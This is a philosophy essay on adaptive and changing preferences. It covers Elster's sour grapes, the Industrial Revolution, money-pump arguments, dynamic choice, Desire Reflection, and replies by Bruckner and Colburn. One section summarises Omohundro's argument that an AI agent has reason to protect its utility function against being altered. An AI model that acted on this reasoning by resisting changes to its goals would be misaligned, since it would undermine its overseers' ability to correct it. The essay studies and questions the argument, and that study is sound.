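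### Was the Industrial Revolution a good thing?

Historians have long argued whether the British became better or worse off between 1750 and 1850, using evidence on wages, illness, death rates and employment. Elster thinks that if the question is about welfare, we also need to know what people wanted, because their wants may have grown faster than their means of satisfying them.

Elster compares Britain before industrialisation, Britain as it became, and a possible Britain where the benefits of industry were greater or more widely shared. The following numbers are invented but fit his assumptions.

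| State of Britain | Total satisfaction with pre-industrial tastes | Total satisfaction with industrial tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 10 | 3 |
| Industrial, as it was | 7 | 6 |
| Industrial, with greater or wider benefits | 8 | 9 |

At the start, people's satisfaction is at 10 and they can imagine nothing better. Industrialisation changes their tastes, so their satisfaction falls to 6, and they know that 9 is possible. If they had to go back, it would fall further, to 3.

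Utilitarians disagree about how precisely we can measure satisfaction. An ordinal utilitarian uses only people's rankings. People rank pre-industrial Britain above industrial Britain by their old tastes and below it by their new ones, so she can't recommend either. A cardinal utilitarian adds up amounts of satisfaction. If people had 10 units before industrialisation and 6 after, she has to say that Britain should have stayed as it was.

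Elster finds this unacceptable. If people were content in 1750 because they had fitted their wants to their poverty, some of the later frustration came with gaining wants of their own. He argues that the smallest loss of welfare cannot always outweigh the largest gain in autonomy, because otherwise we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers. He does not claim that autonomy always matters more than welfare.

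Holton states the most extreme form of the problem of guidance in his preface to *Sour Grapes*. If people's preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them could not help anyone choose a policy. Nobody adapts that completely, but much less adaptation is enough to create the problem for an ordinal utilitarian, who cannot choose between two ways of life if each leads people to prefer the one they are living.

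The weakest part of Elster's argument is his assumption about why people were frustrated. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War found more frustration about promotion in the branches where promotion was more common. The sociologist Robert Merton thought frequent promotions had given the men excessive hopes. Elster suggests they may instead have released the men from adaptive preferences, since soldiers with almost no chance of promotion may have stopped wanting it. The difference matters because a utilitarian can disregard frustration that comes from an irrational belief, but has no similar reason to disregard frustration that comes from greater ambition. If the British were unhappy because they expected too much, she need not condemn the Industrial Revolution. Elster answers that even a realistic hope of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied, but he isn't sure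 of this and admits that it leaves a gap in his argument.

Elster's own tests also give conflicting results for this example. As Mongin observes, the British now wanted something better than they could get, which suggests autonomy, but their strict preference between the old Britain and the new one had reversed, which violates the formal condition. Elster could reply that passing either test is enough to suggest that people have escaped adaptation, and he does treat the tests this way in one passage. But then the ban on reversals is no longer a condition every autonomous preference must meet.

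### How a utilitarian might reply

Barry thinks Elster reaches his conclusion too easily. Hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear whose preferences between the two dates we should consult. Barry imagines asking a man in 1850 whether he would rather be in the position of Joe Higgins, who lived a century earlier. The man might say that Joe's life looks tough but would probably have been all right if he had grown up as Joe, which hardly settles which period was better.

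Barry also objects to how Elster measures satisfaction. Elster seems to count unsatisfied wants and treat fewer as better, but a utilitarian could count satisfied wants and treat more as better. Suppose a villager has three wants and satisfies them all, while his grandson in Manchester has ten and satisfies six. The grandson has four unsatisfied wants and his grandfather has none, but the grandson has satisfied twice as many, so a utilitarian who counts satisfied wants can welcome the change.

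Barry does not offer this as the last word, and it has an awkward consequence. If more satisfied wants are always better, we can improve people's lives by giving them wants that are easy to satisfy. Utilitarians usually assume that we should satisfy people's wants by changing their circumstances, but the theory also permits changing the wants themselves.

Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it is sometimes right to change what a person wants. A teenager, Ann, longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no amount of lessons will fix. If her parents care about her getting what she wants, they should try to interest her in painting or sport. Later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her fiancé wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so both can be satisfied only if one of them changes what they want.

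But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Connecting everyone to this machine would maximise the satisfaction of preferences, and Zinke, like most people, finds the idea repellent. Pointing out that people would strongly prefer to be left alone doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the machine can change that preference first.

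Zinke therefore considers a rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. This rule handles the case of Ann and the machine. But a utilitarian who values only satisfaction has no reason to put actual preferences first, and the reasons that come to mind, such as respect for autonomy, are ones that Elster accused utilitarians of leaving out.

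The rule also requires us to fetch the grapes for the fox only while he wants them. Once he prefers to go without, it gives us no reason to offer them. Zinke allows that the preferences that count may be those a person would have after calm, well-informed thought. But a fox who has simply lost his desire has no false belief to correct, so such thought might not bring the desire back. Holton says the fox would have done better if we had given him the grapes. To agree, a utilitarian needs some measure of how well the fox's life goes other than his current wants.

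### Broken plans and bad origins

In 1979, Elster asked whether a person's choices are consistent over time. In 1983, he asked how her preferences came about, which is a separate test because she can pass either one and fail the other.

| Case | Does she abandon a plan without learning anything new? | Did her preference arise in the wrong way? |
|---|---|---|
| She plans to wait for 100, then takes 50 when it is within reach | Yes | Not necessarily |
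| She stops wanting what she cannot have, and never wants it again | No | Yes |
| She tries city life and discovers that she likes it | No | No |
| She trains herself to want less | No | No, unless the wish to do so was itself not her own |

Consider a woman who grew up expecting very little. She makes modest plans, keeps to them, and never wishes she had chosen otherwise. She doesn't need to bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did, because she doesn't expect her preferences to change and they never do. By Elster's 1983 standard, her steadiness may be a sign that something has gone wrong. If she later moved somewhere with more opportunities and became restless, Elster might see the change as a gain in autonomy, even if it made her less happy.

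The 1983 book does not support a general complaint against changing preferences either. It comes closer than the 1979 book to the claim that Carroll and colleagues attribute to Elster, since in it he calls some preferences irrational because of how they changed. But he also thinks that ethics requires people to revise their preferences by learning, and he wants others to be freed from preferences they formed by adapting. Barry asked, as later critics would, why spontaneous adaptation should count as irrational when it might just be good luck.

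## The argument that changing preferences lead to certain loss

Elster criticises particular changes of preference for how they came about. A more general argument applies whatever the cause, because it depends only on what a person loses by changing. On Monday, Ann owns a book but would rather have a ticket for Saturday's concert, so she pays a merchant 5 to swap. On Friday she would rather have the book, and pays him another 5 to swap back. She now has the book she started with and is 10 poorer.

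Suppose that on each day the item she prefers is worth 20 to her and the other is worth 10.

| Outcome | Value to Ann on Monday | Value to Ann on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Book, no swaps | 10 | 20 |
| Ticket, 5 poorer | 20 − 5 = 15 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Book, 10 poorer | 10 − 10 = 0 | 20 − 10 = 10 |

Monday's swap takes her from 10 to 15 by her values on Monday, and Friday's swap takes her from 5 to 10 by her values on Friday. Although she values concerts differently on the two days, on both she would rather have made no swaps than have the same book and be 10 poorer. The two trades form a money pump, and the merchant can keep charging her if her tastes keep changing back and forth.

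The argument applies whether Ann's taste for concerts faded through age, illness or sour grapes. The critic doesn't need a theory of autonomy, because Ann does badly as judged by her own preferences. If the argument works, even someone who accepts only the thin theory of rationality has a reason to object to changing preferences.

Philosophers mostly use money pumps to argue against preferences that form a cycle at a single time. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in each case prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. A merchant can charge her for moving from three lumps to two, from two to one, and from one back to three. If paying to end up where she began shows that she is irrational, it seems that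 it should show that Ann is irrational too.

### What Ann could have known

Suppose Ann swaps back on Friday because she has just read that the singer is ill. She is still 10 poorer and wishes she had kept the book, but nobody would call her irrational. If the merchant already knew about the illness on Monday, he made a certain profit only because he knew more than she did. Gustafsson therefore requires that the victim of a money pump know in advance which offers are coming and what her choices will be.

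Under this requirement, Ann is also not irrational when her taste changes without warning. On Monday she had good reason to think she would enjoy the concert, and on Friday she paid a fair price for what she then preferred. Each decision was sensible, and the loss was certain only in hindsight. If she had bought and returned concert tickets every month for years and still expected to keep this one, she would be at fault, but only for her forecast.

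If she does foresee how her preferences will change by Friday, she can reason backwards. She knows that if she has the ticket on Friday, she will pay to get rid of it, so on Monday she is choosing between keeping the book and ending up with the same book and 10 less in money. She declines the swap and loses nothing. Her preferences change as much as before, so in this example the loss came from failing to foresee the change, or from ignoring it.

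### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planning

Hammond distinguished naive from sophisticated choice in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice* (1976), and the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third method, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Ann ends up in different rows of the table depending on which method she uses.

If Ann is naive, she starts on the plan she likes best on Monday, which is to buy the ticket and keep it (worth 15). On Friday she plans again and swaps back, so she ends up with the book and 10 less.

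If she is sophisticated, she keeps the book, which is worth 10 to her on Monday and 20 on Friday. She does better than the naive Ann by both days' values, but on Monday she gives up an outcome worth 15 because she can't trust herself.

*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* considers a person spreading her consumption of a single good over time. It gives conditions under which she would choose the same plan whether she was a naive or a sophisticated planner, and would never revise it. Under these conditions she behaves as if her tastes didn't change, which reduces the danger of a certain loss.

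If Ann is resolute, she buys the ticket and keeps it on Friday because that was her plan. This gives her the best result by Monday's values, 15. But on Friday she is keeping something worth 5 when she could exchange it for something worth 10. McClennen defends resolution by arguing that resolute people do better over time than sophisticated ones. Here that is true only by Monday's values, because a sophisticated Ann is far better off by Friday's, with 20.

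Gustafsson asks how a resolute person can keep to her plan. He thinks Ann is irrational if she keeps the ticket although she prefers the book, all things considered, because her reason for making the plan no longer holds. If making the plan stops her preference from changing, she is no longer an example of changing preferences. If it leaves her unable to swap, she has bound herself as Ulysses did, an option the original story didn't give her.

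Ann may care about keeping to her plans. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too, on the grounds that having decided something in the past is no reason to do it now. That seems too strong, because if Ann wants to be able to rely on herself, she still has a reason on Friday to keep to her plan. But if keeping to it is worth more than 5 to her, then on Friday she prefers keeping the ticket after all, and the merchant can't tempt her.

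### When foresight is not enough

Ann's foresight protected her because she could refuse Monday's swap. Suppose instead that she already owns the ticket on Monday, and that on Friday the merchant will offer her the book in exchange for the ticket and 5. She knows she will accept. By Monday's values, the book less 5 is worth only 5, while the ticket is worth 20. On Monday the merchant offers to stay away on Friday if she pays him 8. She pays, because the ticket less 8 is worth 12, which is more than 5.

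Ann has paid 8 to keep a ticket she already owned. Although she foresaw everything, she has suffered a certain loss, because on both days she would rather have the ticket without having paid. Having it without paying is worth 20 to her on Monday, compared with 12 if she pays, and 10 on Friday, compared with 2.

Gustafsson uses a similar device against circular preferences. Suppose someone owns A and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A merchant first offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A, and if she refuses that, C for A. She foresees that she would accept C at the last step, so she would take B at the step before to avoid it. Since she prefers A to B by more than the fee, she pays at the start. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, shows another way to exploit someone who plans ahead, using a merchant who keeps making offers after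 she refuses. But he also questions whether being open to exploitation proves that someone is irrational.

Ann's case is open to doubt, because her 8 buys something. Without the payment, her Friday self would have the book less 5, worth 15 on Friday, instead of the ticket less 8, worth 2. Her two selves want different things, and the merchant profits from their conflict much as a lawyer profits from a family dispute.

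Such a loss doesn't require a merchant. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Hedden adapts an example of Derek Parfit's about a Russian nobleman. At 20, he is a fervent leftist who knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that commits $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones, but the two gifts would cancel out.

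| Gifts | His ranking at 20 | His ranking at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| To the left only | 1st | 4th |
| None | 2nd | 2nd |
| To both | 3rd | 3rd |
| To the right only | 4th | 1st |

At 20, he prefers to sign no matter what he will do later, and at 60, he prefers to give to the right no matter what he did earlier. He therefore gives away the whole inheritance to no effect, although at both ages he would rather have kept it. Foreseeing his later gift doesn't help, since it only gives him a reason to offset it.

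Resolution looks better here than it did for Ann, because both selves would gain if the nobleman could resolve to give nothing and keep to it. The example also supports the critic of changing preferences. If the nobleman had been a lukewarm moderate all his life, he would have kept his money, and both his leftist self and his rightist self prefer that to what happens.

But two brothers with opposed politics could waste their money in the same way, and nobody would conclude that their disagreement was irrational. Hedden points out that the nobleman's case has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both refuse. We don't usually infer from the bad outcome for the pair that either prisoner's preferences are irrational.

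Gustafsson rejects this comparison for circular preferences, because the coffee drinker has the same preferences throughout, while a prisoner's dilemma requires people who want different things. This reply doesn't apply to the nobleman, who wants different things at 20 and at 60, and Gustafsson doesn't try to extend it to that case. He writes that there seems to be nothing irrational about revising one's preferences, and he holds preferences constant in his own money pumps.

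### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from regret instead of money. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and he proposes a principle called Desire Reflection. Write Des₁(X) for how desirable X is to someone now, Des₂(X) for how desirable it will be to her later, and E₁ for the average she now expects, weighted by probability. The principle is

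Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Suppose a concert ticket is worth 30 to a woman if the singer performs and 10 if an understudy does. She thinks the two equally likely, so the ticket is worth 20 to her today. Tomorrow she will learn who is singing, and it will be worth either 30 or 10. The average is still 20, so she satisfies the principle even though she is certain the value will change. Ann violates it, because the ticket is worth 20 to her on Monday and she knows it will be worth 10 on Friday.

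The principle allows many ordinary changes of taste, provided that people take them into account when they plan. Arntzenius says that someone may prefer the taste of bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she may not now prefer to get a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that lunch.

Arntzenius supports this argument with a money pump in which a customer pays 10 cents today to change a later order from orange juice to coffee, and 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. He concedes that a customer who foresees this can decline the first change, but he still finds such foreseeable switches "deeply worrying", as he does circular preferences.

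One objection is that it may make no sense to compare how strongly someone desires a thing at different times. Arntzenius takes no position on this and requires only that some permissible choice of scale make the equation true. A person who seems to want everything twice as much in the morning meets this requirement, but Ann doesn't, because no permissible change of scale turns a preference for the ticket into a preference for the book.

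A more serious objection is that a later desire may not deserve deference. Arntzenius imagines a friend who shares your initial beliefs and your utilities, and who learns something he is not allowed to tell you. If he advises you what to do, you should take his advice, and for the same reason you should defer to a future self who will know more. But this argument depends on the friend wanting what you want. If his tastes differ from yours, he may advise you to choose the book only because he likes books. When Ann's tastes change and she learns nothing, her Friday self is like the friend with different tastes.

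Arntzenius draws only a limited conclusion from the friend. His principle, Weak Desire Reflection, forbids violations that result merely from taking in new evidence, and his paper relies on nothing stronger. In his blog post *Desire Reflection*, Wolfgang Schwarz likewise treats the principle as plausible only if nothing like a knock on the head happens between the two times. A man who learns that an injury will make him enjoy cruelty has no reason to start valuing cruelty today.

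### Judging one moment at a time

Hedden goes further and denies that rationality imposes any requirements across time. He defends this view at length in *Reasons without Persons* (2015). *Reasons without Humans*, Lenman's critical review of the book, quotes its two central claims. The first is that all requirements of rationality are synchronic, meaning that they apply at a single time. The second is that, when you work out what you ought to think or do, your beliefs about your attitudes at other times play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. For Ann on Monday, knowing that she will prefer the book on Friday is like knowing that her sister prefers it.

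In his earlier work, Hedden reached this position by asking what a person's options are. A critic might say that the nobleman ought to make the early gift and ought to make the late one, given what he wants each time, but ought not to make both. The critic would conclude that his preferences are irrational, since he can't meet all three demands. Hedden replies that "ought" doesn't apply to the pair of gifts. He gives the example of a hiker at a swollen creek who could in fact wade across but seriously doubts that she can. It would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. What she ought to do must depend on what she believes and wants now, and must be something she can do now. Hedden argues that only decisions meet both conditions. At 20, the nobleman can decide how to act at 60, but he can't carry out that decision until he is 60.

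Whether he made a mistake depends on what he believed when he decided. If he thought at 20 that his decision would bind him for life, he should have decided to give to the left and never to the right, and it was irrational to sign the contract without ruling out the later gift. If he thought that he couldn't control his older self, both signing and the later gift were reasonable, even though together they lose him money.

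Hedden suggests that circular preferences are still irrational, because nobody can have more reason to want A than B, B than C, and C than A. This objection concerns preferences held at a single time and doesn't depend on merchants. It doesn't apply to Ann, whose preferences aren't circular on either day.

On this view, someone can undo every plan he makes without being open to criticism. Suppose a man enrols on a new course every Monday and withdraws every Friday. He has tried law, carpentry and Greek, and each decision suited what he wanted that day. Hedden has no rule against the pattern as a whole, but he can still criticise much of what the man does. After a hundred withdrawals it is unreasonable to expect to finish the next course, and if the man expects to withdraw, the fee is probably a waste by his present standards. Hedden also allows that being unable to control one's later conduct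 by deciding may be a failing. But if the courses are free, and the man expects to leave and doesn't mind, Hedden has nothing left to criticise.

A critic can accept that people's tastes change and still object to how they pursue their lasting aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) concentrates on people who have large, ongoing concerns that their successive choices serve badly. If the man has wanted all along to master some subject, his behaviour frustrates that desire. Ann likewise wants money on both days. If the man has no lasting aim, the critic has to argue that he ought to have one, and a money pump doesn't show that.

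### An agent that protects its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a different argument for stability in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An AI system that judges actions by a utility function will also use that function to judge a proposal to replace it. Suppose its present function is U and the replacement is V. Let a be the action that U ranks highest and b the action that V ranks highest. Then

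U(b) ≤ U(a)

The system can't gain, by its present standard, from becoming an agent that does b, and it will usually lose. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. This is a disaster by the agent's original function, because it will now destroy the books it used to collect. The agent therefore has a strong reason to protect its utility function before anyone alters it.

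The inequality assumes that the utility function affects the world only through the actions it leads to. Omohundro recognises exceptions. For example, an agent might gain by coming to want revenge even when taking it would harm the agent, if its opponents could see this desire and would leave it alone.

None of this makes it irrational to have changed. Once the agent has V, the same reasoning gives it a reason to protect V and resist a return to U, so the argument can't show that U was right. Having a reason to prevent something also doesn't make it irrational once it happens. A householder who left her door unlocked may have been careless, but being burgled is not an error of reasoning. Similarly, an agent that could easily have stopped the arsonist and didn't may have decided badly before the change, but this doesn't make its later preferences irrational.

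The argument also depends on what the present preferences are about. The book lover wants the books to survive whether or not he will still care about them, so he has reason to guard against losing his love of books. But a man choosing Saturday's dinner usually wants whatever he will enjoy on Saturday. If he expects that he will no longer like curry by then, he has no reason to defend his present taste for it and can order something else.

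## Bruckner's defence and other replies to Elster

Ann could escape the money pump by planning ahead, but this wouldn't help the fox, because Elster objects to how the fox's preference arose, whether or not the fox loses anything by it. Replying to this objection in a 2009 article, Bruckner accepts that some adaptive preferences are irrational, but argues that many of those that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. This puts him in a minority, since Costella reports in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences* that most scholars agree with Elster that a preference must be autonomous to be rational.

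### The argument step by step

Bruckner calls a preference adaptive if it is "regimented in response to an agent's set of feasible options". He includes preferences that people form this way from the start, as well as those they change. If a girl grows up wanting to be a fisherman because her village offers no other work, her preference is adaptive even though she never gave up another ambition.

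Bruckner sets aside preference changes that come from false beliefs. He is interested in cases where people come to think less of what they can't have or more of what they can. He contrasts his own example, a job seeker named Zvi, with a similar job seeker invented by the philosopher David Zimmerman. Zimmerman's job seeker gets himself to believe falsehoods about a job he decides not to pursue, so we can criticise him for his beliefs without any theory of preferences.

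Bruckner also excludes some tastes that merely reflect a person's past. The philosopher Ann Levey loves meatloaf because she grew up eating her mother's excellent meatloaf, and dislikes high heels and make-up because her brothers ridiculed her when she first tried them. Levey counts these as adaptive preferences, but Bruckner doesn't. Levey's love of meatloaf presumably isn't a response to other dinners being unavailable.

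Bruckner's argument starts from the claim that ordinary preferences give people defeasible reasons for action, meaning reasons that other considerations can override. If a man wants to learn the cello, he has some reason to take lessons, though his debts may be a better reason not to. Bruckner acknowledges that this claim is controversial and doesn't defend it. Some philosophers deny that a sudden urge to drink cyanide gives anyone even a weak reason to drink it.

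Bruckner then observes that our past choices generally affect our preferences. Someone who took up the cello at ten will probably care more about cello music at forty than he would have otherwise. If this sort of influence made a preference irrational, few preferences would be rational. Bruckner therefore presumes that adaptive preferences are rational too, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

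For Bruckner, that reason is the person's own disapproval. On his criterion, an adaptive preference is rational provided that she would endorse it if she reflected on it. She need not have done so. Most people have never asked themselves whether they are right to like their jobs, and Bruckner doesn't think that alone makes their preferences irrational.

The defence is weakest where it moves from preferences shaped by past choices to preferences shaped by limited options. A person's past choices at least reflect what she wanted at the time, while the limits on her options may reflect only what somebody else would allow. A critic can agree that nearly every preference has a history and still trust some histories more than others. The defence therefore depends mostly on the criterion of endorsement.

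### The fox and the second-choice career

Suppose the fox still thinks the grapes are sweet but has stopped wanting them. On reflection, he might say it was silly to stop wanting good fruit just because he couldn't reach it. Then he doesn't endorse his preference, and it is irrational by Bruckner's criterion. But he might instead say that there is plenty to eat on the ground and he is glad to be rid of a useless craving. Then his preference is rational by that criterion, although it arose in the same way. Elster would call it irrational in both cases.

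Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, describes the typical adaptive preference as a desire scaled back to fit what is probable or at least possible. But giving up a desire is different from coming to think its object undesirable. The fox has a good reason to give up his desire for the grapes, since longing for them only makes him miserable. His failure to reach them gives him no reason to think they are worth less. A sensible fox might therefore endorse losing his desire without endorsing a low opinion of grapes.

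Suppose that Marta trains as a concert pianist, fails her auditions and takes a job teaching children. At first the job is a consolation, but ten years later she would keep teaching even if an orchestra offered her a contract. She never decided to feel this way. Her preference still passes Bruckner's test, because if she thought about it, she would remember the auditions, admit that she started teaching because she had to, and say that she is glad she did.

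Elster might approve of it too, if Marta has discovered what teaching is like. But suppose that discovery explains only part of the change, and the rest came from the pain of wanting a career she couldn't have. Elster would say that her preference isn't autonomous to the extent that this pain caused it. For Bruckner, her endorsement is enough. They can agree about Stoics, people who learn from experience and people who deceive themselves, so their disagreement is narrow. It concerns preferences that formed without someone's awareness and that she would endorse on reflection.

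Bruckner also says that preferences like Marta's can be worth pursuing. He rejects the opposing view, which he thinks Richard Kraut puts well, that the worth of a person's desires depends on her talents and potential. On that view, if Marta could have been a great pianist and aimed low to avoid frustration, she has wasted her life, however happy she is. Bruckner also cites psychological research on personal goals and well-being, including a study of prisoners' aspirations. But evidence that people are happier when they aim at what they can reach wouldn't refute Elster, who accepts that people may become less happy when they lose their adaptive preferences.

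Costella thinks that Elster's supporters have confused the rationality of a preference with its contribution to a person's well-being. Marta, for example, may have missed a better life on the stage and still be entirely rational in preferring the classroom now.

### When the judge has adapted too

The main objection to Bruckner is that a person's appraisal of her preferences may have adapted along with them. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but also strongly prefers not to have such disobedient preferences. If she reflected, she would presumably side with obedience. Friedman thinks she might be more autonomous if she acted on her dislike of the dishes and tried to change her opinion of that dislike.

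Bruckner could accept Friedman's verdict, because her example is about autonomy and his criterion is about rationality. He could say that the woman's wish to obey is rational and also the product of an unjust upbringing. Calling it rational would not excuse her husband. David Enoch makes a related point about consent. If he hands his wallet to a threatening robber, even enthusiastically, the robber doesn't acquire a right to it.

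This is a good reply, but it concedes much of Elster's argument. Elster argued that the fox's contentment is weak evidence that anyone has treated the fox well. If Bruckner says the wife's endorsement doesn't show that her situation is acceptable, he has to say the same about her contentment, and a government can't cite either as proof that nothing needs to change.

Bruckner could also point out that some people who seem to have adapted have not changed their preferences at all. A woman may stay with a violent husband because she would otherwise be homeless. If she would leave once someone offered her a safe flat, she preferred safety all along and was choosing the least bad of her options. She needed a better option, or to know that one existed. But this reply doesn't cover a woman who would refuse the flat.

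On some philosophical theories, women who accept domestic violence are irrational or lack autonomy, while on others, accepting it can be a sound response to the available alternatives. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, contrasts these theories. Her acceptance is easier to call sound if she has nowhere else to go than if she would turn down a safe flat.

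Bruckner leaves open what kind of reflection is enough. He admits that not just any kind will do, since someone could reflect on circular preferences and endorse them. But he also thinks it would be too much to require critical reflection with full information about every alternative.

One could require that the person be able to seriously consider having a different preference. A brainwashed man can examine his new wish and work out how to fulfil it, but he may be unable to take any alternative seriously, in which case his endorsement would not count. The wife, however, might pass this test. She may know women who live differently, think hard about their lives, and still prefer to obey. A critic who still objects would have to say that her values are mistaken. That is a claim about what is good for her, and it would apply however her preference arose.

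### Preferences about preferences

Bruckner's criterion resembles an appeal to second-order preferences, such as the Stoic's preference for wanting only what he can get. Harry Frankfurt made these familiar with his example of an unwilling addict, who prefers to take the drug but would prefer not to have that preference. On one influential view, the addict's second-order preference represents what he really wants. Gerald Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order ones.

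This view threatens a regress. If the addict's craving needs the approval of a second-order preference, the second-order preference seems to need the approval of a third-order one, and so on. If the second-order preference needs no approval, it is unclear why the craving does. Gary Watson argued that second-order preferences are just more desires, so including them in a conflict adds competing desires without giving any of them special authority.

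Bruckner largely agrees with Watson, and denies that second-order preferences override first-order ones. He discusses A. C. W. Bethel's example of a man who wants a Porsche, wishes he didn't, and concludes that he should get rid of the wish because it is spoiling his fun. The man's considered judgement goes against his second-order preference. When Bruckner asks whether someone would endorse a preference, he is asking about her considered judgement, so a stray wish to be different doesn't count.

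He proposes to put second-order preferences in the same ranking as all the others. To do this, we can treat having a preference as part of an outcome. A smoker might rank the possibilities as follows, from best to worst.

| Rank | Does she crave cigarettes? | Does she smoke? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes |

While she has the craving, she prefers to smoke, because she ranks craving and smoking above craving and abstaining. She would also prefer to be without the craving, because she ranks neither craving nor smoking highest. These preferences don't contradict each other. If someone offers her a cigarette tonight, she can't get rid of the craving in time, so her wish to be rid of it makes no difference and she does best to smoke. If someone offers her a pill that would remove the craving, she should take it. This fits Bruckner's view that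 second-order preferences matter only for actions that change or maintain first-order preferences.

The regress doesn't arise for this ranking, because no preference in it has to authorise another. But the whole ranking might have adapted to her circumstances. If her employer sells cigarettes and has spent years persuading her that quitting is miserable, that may be why she ranks craving cigarettes but abstaining so low. Bruckner still needs to say how well someone must reflect before her judgement counts.

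### Hidden causes

Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation is bad, but thinks Elster fails to explain why. Elster leaves it unclear whether he objects that the fox is irrational or that it lacks autonomy. For his purposes, he treats autonomy as whatever remains after removing desires formed in the irrational ways he lists. Colburn objects that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is to say why those ways of forming desires are bad, and Elster uses their badness to define autonomy.

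Colburn also thinks Elster fails to distinguish the fox from someone who deliberately shapes her own character. Elster sometimes says the fox's change is purely causal, but deliberate changes have causes too. He also says the change happens unconsciously, but so do hunger and sleepiness, and nobody thinks those are defects of autonomy. Elster further suggests that second-order preferences guide people who plan their characters, while blind drives guide the fox. But the wife in Friedman's example might unconsciously suppress her dislike of the dishes because of her second-order preference for obedience, and someone who is always hungry might consciously cultivate a taste for cheap food just to get more of it.

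Luc Bovens proposed another way to distinguish adaptive preferences from character planning in 1992. As Colburn summarises it, people with adaptive preferences change how they rank particular things without reasoning about what kinds of thing those are, while people who plan their characters can also change their reasons for the ranking. Suppose that two men fail to buy the same house by the sea. Tom decides that he never liked it but still thinks a sea view is worth a great deal, so his new ranking doesn't fit his reasons. Paul decides that quiet matters more to him than a view and revises his opinion of every house on the coast, so his ranking does fit his reasons.

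On this account, even the thin theory of rationality might give grounds for criticising Tom, since his view of one house is hard to reconcile with his view of houses in general. But anyone who adapts thoroughly enough escapes this criticism. Zimmerman, who thinks Bovens was wrong to concentrate on the content of preferences, gives the example of a fox who convinces himself that all vermilion grapes are sour. The fox's opinion of the grapes above him is consistent with his opinion of vermilion grapes in general, but he formed both opinions because he couldn't reach the bunch he wanted.

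Colburn's own explanation is that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. People don't know the causes of many of their tastes, but they could often find out without the tastes changing. The fox's change seems to depend on his ignorance, since it would presumably stop if he noticed that he was losing interest in the grapes only because they were too high. Planning one's own character can never be covert in this way. Colburn thinks that covert influence undermines autonomy because the person has not decided on the preference for herself.

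In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that Colburn hasn't shown anything to be wrong with preferences formed in this way. He considers someone who likes ice cream because of an influence she doesn't know about, and who still likes it after learning what the influence was. The influence explains how she came to like ice cream, but her justification for eating it may simply be that it tastes good. Bruckner thinks Colburn conflates the explanation with the justification. He adds that what caused a preference may differ from what sustains it now. For example, Marta may have come to like teaching because her auditions failed, but still like it because of her pupils.

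Colburn could respond that a hidden cause is a problem only if the person would reject her preference on discovering it. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic to this condition. Bruckner also says that if he revised his 2009 article, he would say more explicitly that people must reflect both on what they prefer and on how they came to prefer it. With these changes, he and Colburn would judge most cases alike. Both would ask whether the fox stands by its preference when told about the high branch, and whether Marta stands by hers when told about her auditions.

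### Drift, habit and manipulation

Bruckner defends adaptive preferences, but much of the argument also applies to the many changes of preference that are not adaptive. Someone who drifts from jazz to opera while she can easily hear both is not adjusting to a lack of options. Her new taste still gives her a reason to buy opera tickets, and she would probably endorse it. The same goes for habits, as long as the person doesn't wish to be rid of them.

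But this defends only the preference she ends up with. It doesn't show that she was rational to change tastes, and it doesn't help with broken plans. The woman who planned to wait for 100 may endorse taking the 50 on day 10, when she can have it immediately, although she would have condemned it on day 0 and may regret it by day 20. To apply the criterion to her, Bruckner would have to say when she should reflect. The timing matters for lasting changes too, because satisfying a new preference can be best for the person who has it even if acquiring it was bad for her earlier self.

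Manipulation is an even harder case. Suppose a company secretly runs a campaign that makes a man want an expensive watch. If he reflects only on the watch, he will probably endorse his preference. If he also learns about the campaign, he may be disgusted, and then Bruckner's revised criterion counts the preference as irrational. But he may shrug and say the watch is still beautiful, in which case the criterion counts his preference as rational. We can still blame the company, as Elster would, for engineering that preference.

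The revised criterion also assumes that the company did not affect the man's judgement. A more thorough campaign could make him want the watch and also persuade him that there is nothing wrong with manipulation. He would then endorse the preference knowing where it came from. The natural remedy is to ask what he would have thought before the campaign, but that would also let the young Marta, who wanted only to perform, overrule the contented teacher she became.

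### Whether adaptation is the problem

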